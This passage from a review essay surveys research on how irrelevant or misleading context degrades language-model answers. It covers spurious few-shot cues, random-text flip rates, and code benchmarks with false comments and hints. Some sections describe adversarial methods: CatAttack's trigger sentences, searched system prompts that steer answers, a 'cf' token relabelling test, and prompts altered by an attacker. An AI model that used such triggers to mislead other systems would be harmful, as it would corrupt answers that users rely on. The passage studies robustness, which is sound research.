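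In another of their tests, planting the cue in one of eight examples hurt performance more than planting it in four. Choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't prevent the harm either. The models were small and predated chat assistants, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran related tests on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of the word-overlap shortcut, and asked the models whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second. The prompt included 16 examples. Eight shared a grammatical pattern and had the same answer, and the other eight were ordinary pairs with the opposite answer. The test pairs all had the pattern, but the correct answer was "yes" for half and "no" for the rest.

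In one of the six patterns, the answer depends on the main verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted. When all eight examples of this pattern had the answer "no", GPT-4 gave nearly every pair the same answer. It scored 51%, with a 98-point gap between its accuracy on "yes" pairs and on "no" pairs.

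With no examples, GPT-4 had already scored only 58%, with a gap of 84 points, so the examples made an existing bias somewhat worse. The same kind of examples raised GPT-3.5 from 59% to 78%, and on some other patterns they raised GPT-4 from about 95% to 100%. Every example had the correct answer, so the examples could teach a model about the task as well as carry a misleading pattern. The study compared the examples only with prompts that had none. A comparison with 16 examples that lacked the pattern would help separate the two effects.

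GPT-4 was more vulnerable when the cue was the best predictor of the labels. In one test, Wang and colleagues took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the letters "cf" into eight of them and relabelled those eight as positive. GPT-4 then labelled 89% of the test reviews containing "cf" as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers started from a random mix of positive and negative reviews, the figure for GPT-4 was 11%.

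The difference makes sense, because in the first test only "cf" distinguished the reviews labelled positive from those labelled negative. A model that learns well from examples will pick up this rule, just as it learns from examples of students that study hours matter. Following the rule is a mistake only if the user wants the model to judge the reviews rather than copy the labelling in the prompt.

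Later models did well on two tests of this kind. In 2025, Gema and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 two tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. In the first, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The right answer depends on the odds, but a model could wrongly rely on the outcome. In the second, the model sees a series of algebra problems that all have the same answer, then solves a similar problem with a different answer. Most of the models scored close to 100% however long they reasoned. However, both tasks had been public for about two years, so the models may have seen them in training. A model can also check its answer to either task by calculation, which it cannot do when predicting a student's grade.

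Gema and colleagues found that examples could still mislead models in the grades task. They altered the data so that studying more correlated with higher grades overall (0.63) but with lower grades within each group of students (about −0.96). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can arise when the groups that study more also have higher grades for some other reason. The models' error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the student to be graded, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from a mixture of groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group.

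The relationship between studying and grades had the same direction in every group, so examples from the wrong group probably misled the models about the level of grades, not about whether studying helps. Increasing the reasoning from about 100 to 20,000 tokens did not reduce the error, presumably because the prompt contained no information about how the other group's grades differed.

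## Answers that change when unrelated text is added

Adding unrelated text to a question can change many of a model's answers even when its average score stays the same. The distractors and examples so far contained information that a model could use in its answer, such as a probability, a piece of code or another student's grade. Text with no connection to the question should do less harm, and average scores often suggest that it does, as in the test of GPT-5.5 with random letters, but they can hide changes in individual answers.

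### Flip rates

A flip rate is the share of questions on which a model goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the prompt includes the added text. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. With unrelated text in the prompt, 40 of those 800 answers become wrong and 38 of the other 200 become right:

| | Right with added text | Wrong with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 760 | 40 |
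| Wrong without it | 38 | 162 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.8%. The flip rate is (40 + 38) / 1,000, or 7.8%. This excludes questions where the model swaps one wrong answer for another.

The added text need not have caused all 78 flips, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gets a question right with probability $p$, two independent runs of the unchanged prompt disagree with probability

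$$2p(1-p).$$

This is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. If the model in the example always gave the same answer to 850 questions and was right half the time on the other 150, two unchanged runs would differ on about 75 questions. The flip rate would then be 7.5% without any added text, so the 7.8% would be almost no evidence that the added text had an effect. If two unchanged runs differed on only 20 questions, the added text would be the likely cause of most of the 78 flips.

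Comparing single runs can also miss real effects. A model might answer a question correctly half the time without the added text and never with it. If researchers run the question once in each condition, one answer will be right and the other wrong half the time. But that is also how often two runs without the added text would differ. To detect the change, researchers have to ask the question many times in each condition.

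### Meaningless text before benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question with added text, two for each of ten texts. Each text was 10,000 tokens of random strings of three to eight letters, with recognisable English words removed. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields; and SimpleQA, whose answers are short facts. The researchers tested eight models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

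They calculated what they call instability rather than a flip rate. For each question, they took the absolute difference between the share of right answers with and without the added text, then averaged these differences over all questions. If a question went from 15 right answers out of 20 to 9, the difference would be 30 percentage points. Instability would equal the flip rate if there were only one added text and the model always answered the same prompt in the same way.

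Chance alone produces some instability, so the researchers estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing both "conditions" from the answers without added text. They also measured the average fall in accuracy on the tenth of questions that suffered most. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Expected from noise | Fall in worst tenth, less noise |
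|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

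GPT-4.1 is the clearest case, because its accuracy did not change but its instability was about three times what noise would produce. For GPT-5.5, noise accounts for nearly half of the observed instability. The measure may also understate the effect of any one text, because it averages over the ten texts first. If one text helps with a question and another hurts, the two changes cancel.

The averages did not always hold steady either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA.

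In one published example, GPT-5.4 was asked for 22 / 2 + 9, once with made-up words added and once without. Both times, it began by choosing 19. Without the added words, it then worked the sum out as 20 and switched to the correct option. With them, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first choice. In another example, the meaningless text helped. Asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, but with the added text it correctly chose E.

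More reasoning mostly reduced the problem, unlike in the counting tasks. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points after subtracting noise, and the drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, even the low reasoning setting removed much of the effect, but going from medium to high did not shrink the drop in the worst tenth any further. These results are compatible with those from the counting tasks, because working through a sum can correct a slip like the one above, and random letters contain nothing a model could build a wrong answer from in a long reasoning trace.

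### Which questions change

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so knowing that a question became harder for GPT-5.4 doesn't help predict whether it became harder for GPT-5.5. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves, the changes in the halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise doesn't explain the lack of correlation between models. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by removing a fixed list of fragile questions. Changes tended to be larger on questions where a model was already uncertain (a correlation of about 0.2), but uncertainty did not predict whether a question would become easier or harder.

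Just ten tokens of made-up words made some answers unstable, though largely on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens. Random web pages and chat histories about other benchmark questions also changed GPT-5.4's answers. The chat histories caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, arguing that consistency comes with competence and that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a model that scores 98% in both conditions can flip on at most 4% of questions. Below that level, a higher score does not guarantee stability. The instruction-tuned version of the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on the older MMLU benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the base version.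 But when Zhang and colleagues added made-up words, its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

### Irrelevant sentences that raise error rates

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for sentences that cause errors in mathematics whatever the problem is, rather than adding random text. Their attack, CatAttack, uses three sentences: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting that the answer might be around a certain number. The question is closer to false context than to irrelevant text, because it hints at the answer.

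The sentences came from additions that had misled DeepSeek V3, a model without long reasoning traces. Of the 574 altered problems that misled V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also answered 114, about a fifth, incorrectly. But when the researchers checked the altered problems by hand, only 60% still had the same meaning as the originals. In the rest, the supposed error might have been a correct answer to a different problem.

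For the main test, the researchers added the three general-purpose sentences to 225 problems from a public collection. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reached 8.0%, or 2.8 times its baseline. The baseline came from ten runs of each unchanged problem.

However, the 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in a single run, and errors are independent, three runs of the unchanged problem would include at least one error with probability

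$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the true figure would be lower. Rajeev and colleagues also do not make clear how many chances their baseline allowed. Still, much of the threefold rise could come from the extra chances.

The results for single sentences are easier to interpret. One sentence multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, another by 2.0, and the third did not raise it. If these results follow the order in which the paper lists the sentences, the cat fact had no effect on R1, although Rajeev and colleagues claim in the abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The counts are also small, since 4.5% of 225 problems is about ten. These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, which was revised that July.

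The added sentences also seemed to lengthen responses. R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as the original in 28% of cases and more than twice as long in 16%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26% and 10%, and for o3-mini 17% and 6%. There is no comparison with repeated runs of the unchanged problems, which can also produce responses that differ a good deal in length.

The suggested number misled models most often. In one problem about the side of a triangle, R1 gave the correct answer of 61 in 2,346 tokens. When a hint said the answer might be around 175, R1 used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, and finally answered 175 because the problem had suggested it, so the wrong answer came directly from the added text, as it did with the 26 board games.

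### Prompts selected to steer answers

Selected text can also push answers in a chosen direction. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that avoid the vocabulary of the task but still change what a model answers. They compared these with direct instructions such as "Always pick the first answer" on four open-weight models. The table shows how often each model did what the researchers wanted. The first pair of columns is for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, and the others are for school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

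| Model | First option: direct | First option: selected | Even number: direct | Even number: selected | Prime number: direct | Prime number: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 83.0% | 82.8% | 70.8% | 75.2% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.2% | 81.5% | 66.5% | 68.6% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.4% | 73.7% | 77.9% | 72.6% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.9% | 99.9% | 89.5% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 15.4% |

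The selected prompt had a large effect on which option the models chose, beating the direct instruction in ten of twelve comparisons across three benchmarks and four models. But these prompts were only partly irrelevant. The researchers had asked for prompts on themes of primacy, so the text hinted at coming first even though it had nothing to do with science questions. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option 99.7% of the time with the readable prompts but 57% of the time with gibberish ones. Much of the steering therefore seems to depend on what the prompts mean.

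The evidence for steering towards kinds of number is weaker. With the selected prompts, all four models gave primes 14% to 15% of the time, as one would expect if about that share of the correct answers are prime. Batorski and colleagues do not include a neutral prompt in this comparison, so readers can't distinguish steering from the ordinary mix of answers. For numbers below 10, the selected prompt worked better than the direct instruction on the two smallest models, but on Qwen3.5-27B the direct instruction worked 78% of the time and the selected prompt only 18%.

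The same kind of search found unrelated prompts that raised accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompts. The prompts transferred poorly between benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with a prompt selected for that benchmark, but only 14.2% with one selected for medical questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with the same medical prompt, and it seems more likely that the model failed to give a number than that it got the arithmetic wrong. Some of the gains elsewhere may also come from how the answers were formatted.

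### Random text and selected text

Tests that add randomly chosen text to a prompt estimate how often a model goes wrong when irrelevant material happens to be there. If the text is instead chosen because it causes wrong answers, the test estimates how badly the model can go wrong when someone picks the material, but not how often such text turns up by accident.

Two older studies compared words chosen to mislead a model with other words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added empty phrases to questions for a system that answered by choosing operations such as "next" or "min". Phrases built from words known to trigger the wrong operations cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases built from other words cut it only to 27.1%. Random words would probably have lowered accuracy more than this second set, which the researchers chose for having little influence. *Exploring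 the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) did test random words. Three of them misled a text classifier 4% to 21% of the time, depending on the dataset. Three words found by search misled it 19% to 46% of the time, even though the search had used a different model.

Neither kind of estimate is exact. Few real prompts contain 10,000 tokens of random made-up words, so the web pages and chat histories that Zhang and colleagues tried are a better guide to ordinary use. A search tends to pick text whose effect on the questions used to select it was partly luck. Rajeev and colleagues and Batorski and colleagues both reduced this problem by measuring the final effect on separate questions. Their results are still only lower limits on the worst case, because a longer search might find more harmful text.

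## Programs with misleading comments and messages

Python doesn't execute comments, so researchers can add a false comment to a program without changing the value it returns, and they still know the correct answer to a question about it. Lam and colleagues used this property to build CodeCrash, a benchmark of 1,279 questions about Python programs. They tested 17 ordinary language models and three reasoning models on it.

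In most code, comments describe what the code does, so a model that relies on them will often be right, even though the correlation is spurious.

### Output prediction and input prediction

In output prediction, the model gets a program and an input and has to state what the program returns. In input prediction, it gets the program and a return value and has to supply an input that produces that value. Output prediction has one right answer, but input prediction can have many. For example, if a function adds up a list of prices, the list 4, 6, 10 can only give 20, but the list 5, 15 and many others also give 20.

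Gu, Rozière and colleagues set out both tasks in *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. They found that many models that scored high on HumanEval, a standard test of writing code, did no better on CRUXEval than earlier models. A model can therefore improve at writing programs without improving at working out what a program does.

CodeCrash includes all 800 CRUXEval functions. A language model generated them, and they all have the uninformative name `f`. The other 479 questions come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode. These programs are more complex than the CRUXEval functions and have meaningful names. CodeCrash uses them only to test output prediction.

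### Changes that leave the result intact

Lam and colleagues illustrate their changes with a short LiveCodeBench program, slightly simplified here:

```python
def minimumCost(s):
    cost = 0
    for k in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[k-1] != s[k]:
            cost += min(k, len(s) - k)
    return cost
```

The question is what `minimumCost("0011")` returns. The loop compares each character with the one before it. The only adjacent characters that differ are the second and third, where `k` is 2, so the function adds the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2 and returns 2.

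Each of the following changes leaves that answer intact:

| Change | Example | Why the result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifiers | `minimumCost(s)` becomes `f(Var_1)` | Names have no effect on the calculation |
| Rewritten conditions | `if s[k-1] != s[k]:` becomes `if (s[k-1] != s[k],)[0]:` | The new line puts the comparison in a one-item tuple and takes it out again |
| Dead code | `while False: temp = s` | The loop never runs |
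| False comment | `return cost  # maps any input to zero` | Python doesn't execute comments |
| False print message | `print("'cost' remains dormant.")` | The line displays text but leaves `cost` alone |
| False hint | `return cost  # The return value is 3` | Python doesn't execute comments |

A further condition combines the first three changes in one program.

GPT-4o wrote the false comments, and the researchers kept only generic ones that plainly contradicted the code. They attached these to program elements such as loops, conditions and assignments. The print messages came from the same pool, so they contain similar falsehoods in a different format. For the hints, GPT-4o received the correct result of each function call and replaced it with a wrong but plausible one. A hint therefore gives a specific wrong answer, while a comment or print message usually misdescribes a step in reaching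 the answer.

The false comments don't change the code, so a clear drop in accuracy must come from how the model handles the added text. But the clean programs have no comments, and CodeCrash has no condition with true or neutral ones, so it can't fully separate the effect of a comment being false from the effect of having a comment at all. Extra text alone probably explains little of the drop, since random letters hardly changed most models' average scores in tests by Zhang and colleagues, though those tests used different questions and newer models.

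The structural changes are harder to interpret. A longer, more roundabout program is harder for both people and models to trace, so a lower score may just mean that the question became more difficult.

### What each change cost

In their published abstract, Lam and colleagues report an average relative drop in output-prediction accuracy of 23.2% when models answered directly, and of 13.8% when they reasoned step by step first. An earlier version of the paper gives the breakdown below, and the plain average of the last four rows matches both published figures. The first two columns of numbers are for direct answers, and the last two combine both sets of programs:

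| Change | CRUXEval, points lost | LiveCodeBench, points lost | Relative drop, direct | Relative drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifiers | 2.4 | 8.2 | 7.8% | not tested |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9% | not tested |
| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 11.4% | not tested |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 24.3% | 14.9% |
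| False print messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 23.8% | 19.5% |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 20.1% | 6.2% |

Chance explains little of this. The researchers sampled three direct answers to each question, and in about 96% of cases all three were correct or all three were wrong.

Renaming mattered mainly on LiveCodeBench, where it removed meaningful names and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost more than 16 points. Renaming removes true information instead of adding false information, so the drop shows how much the models had been relying on names. A name like `minimumCost` hints at what the function is for and may also help a model recognise a LeetCode problem from its training data. Either could let the model answer correctly without tracing the code.

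Together, the three structural changes lowered scores by 14.0 points across both sets of programs, slightly more than the 12.6-point sum of their separate effects. In one published case, DeepSeek-V3 worked through such a program step by step and correctly dismissed several pieces of dead code, but then mistook a working line for part of a loop that never runs. The model seems to have lost track of the program's layout rather than trusted a false cue.

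False comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, about twice as much as dead code did. To check that the comments were responsible, the researchers tested several Qwen models on CRUXEval while varying the probability of adding a comment at each possible place from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell as the comments became denser, and fell faster for the smaller models.

Models differed in which kind of text misled them most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.1 points to false comments and 7.9 to print messages, but 32.1 to hints. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 points to comments and 33.2 to print messages, but 12.9 to hints. Ranking these two models by their losses to hints would therefore give the wrong order for comments and print messages, and vice versa.

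Hints did far more harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues conclude that models rely on a hint more when the task is too complex for them. That may be part of the reason, but the two sets were similarly difficult when the models answered directly, with average clean scores of 59% on CRUXEval and 54% on LiveCodeBench.

The researchers also conclude that larger models within a family are generally more robust, except for the Gemini models. For the Llama 3.1 models, this holds only for relative drops. Averaged over the four main conditions, with half the weight on the combined structural changes, the relative drop was 23% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16% for the 405-billion-parameter model, but the larger model lost slightly more percentage points (9.1 against 8.1).

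### Working through the program first

Step-by-step reasoning helped most against false hints. On LiveCodeBench, the hints reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.5% to 47.3% when it answered directly. When it traced the program first, it scored 94.4% without the hints and 94.8% with them.

A model can easily check a hint about the return value by working out the value and comparing the two. When it has to answer at once, though, the prompt already contains a plausible number in the right format, and the copying tendency that Niu and colleagues measured would favour that number. A generic false comment can mislead the model earlier, while it is still working out the value. If the comment leads the model to skip a loop, the model will arrive at a wrong value and have nothing to compare it with. This would explain why comments and print messages still reduced accuracy even when models wrote out their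 steps.

Print messages are the clearest case. With step-by-step reasoning, the relative drop in accuracy they caused shrank from 23.8% to 19.5%, but the drop in percentage points grew from 13.3 to 14.6 because accuracy without the messages was much higher. Lam and colleagues observed that models usually included the print statements in their written steps. A print statement is part of the program, so tracing the code line by line involves processing it, and the false message then becomes part of the model's reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 76.2% to 33.8% in this condition.

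Some of the remaining loss might come from the 2,000-token limit on step-by-step answers. The researchers discarded longer answers, which could lower scores on the messier programs. They also tried telling models to ignore the comments, which a later section covers.

### Reasoning models and false hints

The three reasoning models were o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, with o3-mini tested at its low and high settings. All of them scored about 99% or more on the clean LiveCodeBench questions. The table shows how many percentage points they lost, and the average number of reasoning tokens on clean programs and on programs with false hints:

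| Model | Structural changes | False comments | Print messages | False hints | Tokens, clean | Tokens, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (low) | 0.6 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

The structural changes made almost no difference to the reasoning models, though they lowered ordinary models' scores by 15.5 points on the same questions. Print messages also did little harm. False comments lowered every reasoning model's score more than print messages did, while ordinary models reasoning step by step showed the opposite pattern. Lam and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models treat comments as authoritative guidance but correctly ignore what a program prints.

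The false hints hurt o3-mini much more than R1. R1 got only three fewer questions right out of 479, while o3-mini on its high setting fell from a perfect score to 71.6%. On CRUXEval, R1 lost about 2 points and o3-mini lost about 13.

The high reasoning setting reduced o3-mini's loss from generic comments from 12.3 to 5.6 points but increased its loss from hints from 19.6 to 28.4. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because the researchers sampled only one answer per question and many questions share a program. The larger loss from hints resembles the results on the counting tasks, in which some models did worse with a larger reasoning budget.

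The 20,000-token limit for o3-mini can't explain the whole drop. At the high setting, the model got 136 questions wrong. If all of those answers had reached the limit, they alone would have raised the average above 5,600 tokens per question, but the actual average was 3,767.

Lam and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's confusion when the hint contradicts the code, and think longer reasoning amplifies that confusion. Alternatively, o3-mini may have correctly worked out what the code returns but taken the comment to be the user's statement of the expected answer. Counting how often the wrong answers matched the hints would help distinguish these explanations.

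### Longer traces and "Reasoning Collapse"

Even when the hints did not change the answer, they made the models use more tokens. On LiveCodeBench, R1 used 2.9 times as many tokens with false hints as without, and QwQ-32B used 2.4 times as many. For o3-mini, the ratio was 3.5 at the high setting but only 1.4 at the low one. Some extra work is reasonable when a comment contradicts the code, because a careful reader would recheck the calculation. The other changes also lengthened the traces. The structural changes, which contained no false statements, raised R1's average from 906 to 1,618 tokens.

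QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. In the case that Lam and colleagues describe in most detail, the program returned −1, but a comment falsely gave the answer as 12. The model correctly calculated −1 near the start. After reaching the comment, it tried to show that 12 was right and repeatedly retraced the program. It then tried possibilities one by one and invented explanations for the 12. Its reasoning trace ended with more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm".

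The researchers call this "Reasoning Collapse". They counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in the trace and found that the running total grew with the square of the trace's length rather than in proportion to it, so the words were becoming more frequent. A quadratic curve fitted the total almost perfectly (R² = 0.9991), but running totals tend to be smooth, so this is weaker evidence than such a high R² would normally be.

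Lam and colleagues argue that the collapse came from the model trying to reconcile the hint with its own correct result, not from a low-level glitch. The earlier stages of the trace support this. The endless repetition at the end could have a more ordinary explanation, since language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word, especially when they sample with little randomness. The study generally used a low sampling temperature of 0.2.

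These cases make up under 1% of the LiveCodeBench questions and account for little of QwQ-32B's average increase in tokens. False hints lowered the model's accuracy by only a point. For most users, a false hint would have made the model slower but not wrong.

### Why false messages can help with input prediction

Generic false messages did not hurt the ordinary models in input prediction. When the models answered directly, false comments raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% relative to the clean baseline, and 14 of the 17 models improved. Print messages raised it by 1.1%. The combined structural changes still lowered accuracy by an average of 26.6% relative to the baseline, and the false hints lowered it by 20.0%.

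Lam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the task having more than one acceptable answer. A false message can encourage a model to ignore part of the program, but the resulting input may still work. Suppose the task is to find an input for which `minimumCost` returns 0, and a false comment describes the loop as having no effect. A model that relies on the comment might treat any input as acceptable and choose a simple one, such as `"0"`. This answer is correct because a single character gives the loop nothing to compare. Relying on the same comment to predict the output for `"0011"` would lead to a wrong answer.

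False hints are harmful in this task too. Each one is a specific wrong input, so a model that copies it fails, even though many other inputs would be acceptable.

With step-by-step reasoning, the benefit of the false comments shrank to 0.8%, and print messages became slightly harmful (−0.5%). That fits the explanation, since a model that traces the program needs a shortcut less. The explanation also means that the higher scores don't show better understanding, because a model can be following the false text in both tasks and only output prediction reveals it.

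### Newer models

The 17 ordinary models in CodeCrash date from 2024 and early 2025. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer group of 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on programs that combined the structural changes, comments, print messages and hints. The models had to predict the programs' outputs. The programs came from fresh problems on the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, and their function names were masked. Performance fell by an average of 14.1%.

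This is lower than the 23.2% in CodeCrash, but the difference doesn't show that models have improved, because TREAT uses different questions and includes several reasoning models, which CodeCrash leaves out of its main average. TREAT's models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. On clean code-reasoning questions, which include both input and output prediction, GPT-5 scored 97.8% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.8%. An average over such a mixed group is a poor guide to the strongest models, especially since o3-mini and R1 differed so much.

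Gao and colleagues work in the same laboratory as Lam, who also co-wrote TREAT. The results extend CodeCrash to newer models and problems but are not an independent check of its methods.

*CoRE*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, addresses a related weakness of code benchmarks, which usually test a model on only one version of each program. CoRE tests whether a model makes consistent predictions for programs that are written differently but do the same thing. It also includes questions about the program's state partway through execution. Such questions could help show where false text causes an error, for example whether a model skipped a loop after reading a false comment or traced the loop correctly and then changed its answer.

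### When the comment is part of the request

Altered comments can also affect the code a model writes, but it is harder to tell whether the result is a mistake. In output prediction, the code alone determines the answer, but when a model completes an unfinished function, a comment may be the only statement of what the user wants, so the model should usually follow it.

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered comments, task descriptions and existing code at the level of characters, words or whole sentences, then checked whether the models still produced working code. 62% of their prompts contained only a task description, the imports and the function's opening line. The rest also included part of the code.

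Changing words generally did the most harm and changing whole sentences the least, while changing characters had mixed results. Replacing a word can change what a request means, so some of these failures may be correct answers to the changed request. The models, which included CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3, were also old or small by current standards.

Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who gains access to a company's server and alters prompts before they reach the model. A developer could cause a similar problem by changing a function and forgetting to update the comment above it. If a model then extends the function according to the old comment, whether it has made an error depends on whether the developer still wants what the comment describes.

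## Faulty code and wrong solutions placed before the task

When a model extends unfinished code, it has to build on the lines already there, including any that contain a mistake. Unlike a comment, which the model can ignore, a faulty line will run as part of the finished program. A similar problem arises when someone asks a model to improve an earlier answer, because that answer may contain useful steps as well as the error that made it wrong.

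### Completing code that contains a potential bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published an early study of this problem, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. An unfinished program is not yet right or wrong, so they define a potential bug as a small edit to a program's opening that makes an ending fail when the same ending worked with the original opening.

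Their example is a function that reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Slightly simplified, the opening with the potential bug is:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

The original has `+=` in the last line. The usual ending returns `True` if `balance` is below zero. With this ending, the altered program wrongly reports an overdraft after a deposit of 1, because its balance is −1. An ending that checks whether `balance` is above zero would also work, because the altered balance is always the negative of the true one.

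Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 faulty program openings by reversing one operator in solutions to HumanEval problems. CodeGen-2B-mono completed 54.9% of the programs correctly when given the original openings and 3.1% when given the altered ones. It did better than that, at 9.3%, when given only the task description and the function's first line. The pattern was the same for three other small models and for a second set of problems that used real mistakes from programming contests.

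In 90% of the altered cases, the model kept writing the same common endings as before. Such functions do usually end that way, but the model failed to account for the one detail that should have changed the ending. This error is almost the reverse of the one in the counting tasks, where models gave too much weight to a detail.

The scores are poor evidence of how often real mistakes ruin a completion, because the test included only edits that made the original ending fail. A model that always wrote that ending would score zero. The models could only add to the code, while a current coding assistant can usually go back and correct the faulty line. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models are so small and old.

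### Repeating a known bug

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models repeat real mistakes from a program's history. It used 546 bugs that developers had fixed by changing existing lines. The bugs came from Defects4J, a public collection of faulty and corrected code from open-source Java projects.

The prompt contained the code before the faulty line but not the line itself. The researchers compared the model's first line with both the faulty line and the corrected one. In one case, the variable `iterator2` should have come from an object called `p2`, but the faulty line took it from `p1`. GPT-3.5 also wrote the line with `p1`.

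The table covers four of the seven models. The last column gives the share of all buggy lines that matched the old bug exactly, where a buggy line is one that equals the old faulty line or resembles it more than the corrected one:

| Model | Wrote the corrected line | Wrote the old faulty line | Buggy lines that match the old bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
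| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |

Guo and colleagues give an average of 44.4% for the last column, but their table doesn't support this figure. Pooling the buggy lines of all seven models gives 39.8%, and averaging the seven percentages gives 36.7%.

The models did better on ordinary lines of the same type, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 reproduced 29.9% of those exactly, compared with 12.3% of the lines that had once contained a bug. But human programmers had also got the once-buggy lines wrong, so those lines may be harder to write.

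Memorisation is a serious confound because Defects4J is public and widely used, and the training data may have included both versions of each line. GPT-4o wrote the corrected line 151 times and the faulty line 152 times, as one might expect if it were recalling one version or the other. In that case, the surrounding code would cue a memorised line, and the model would not need to work out what the program should do.

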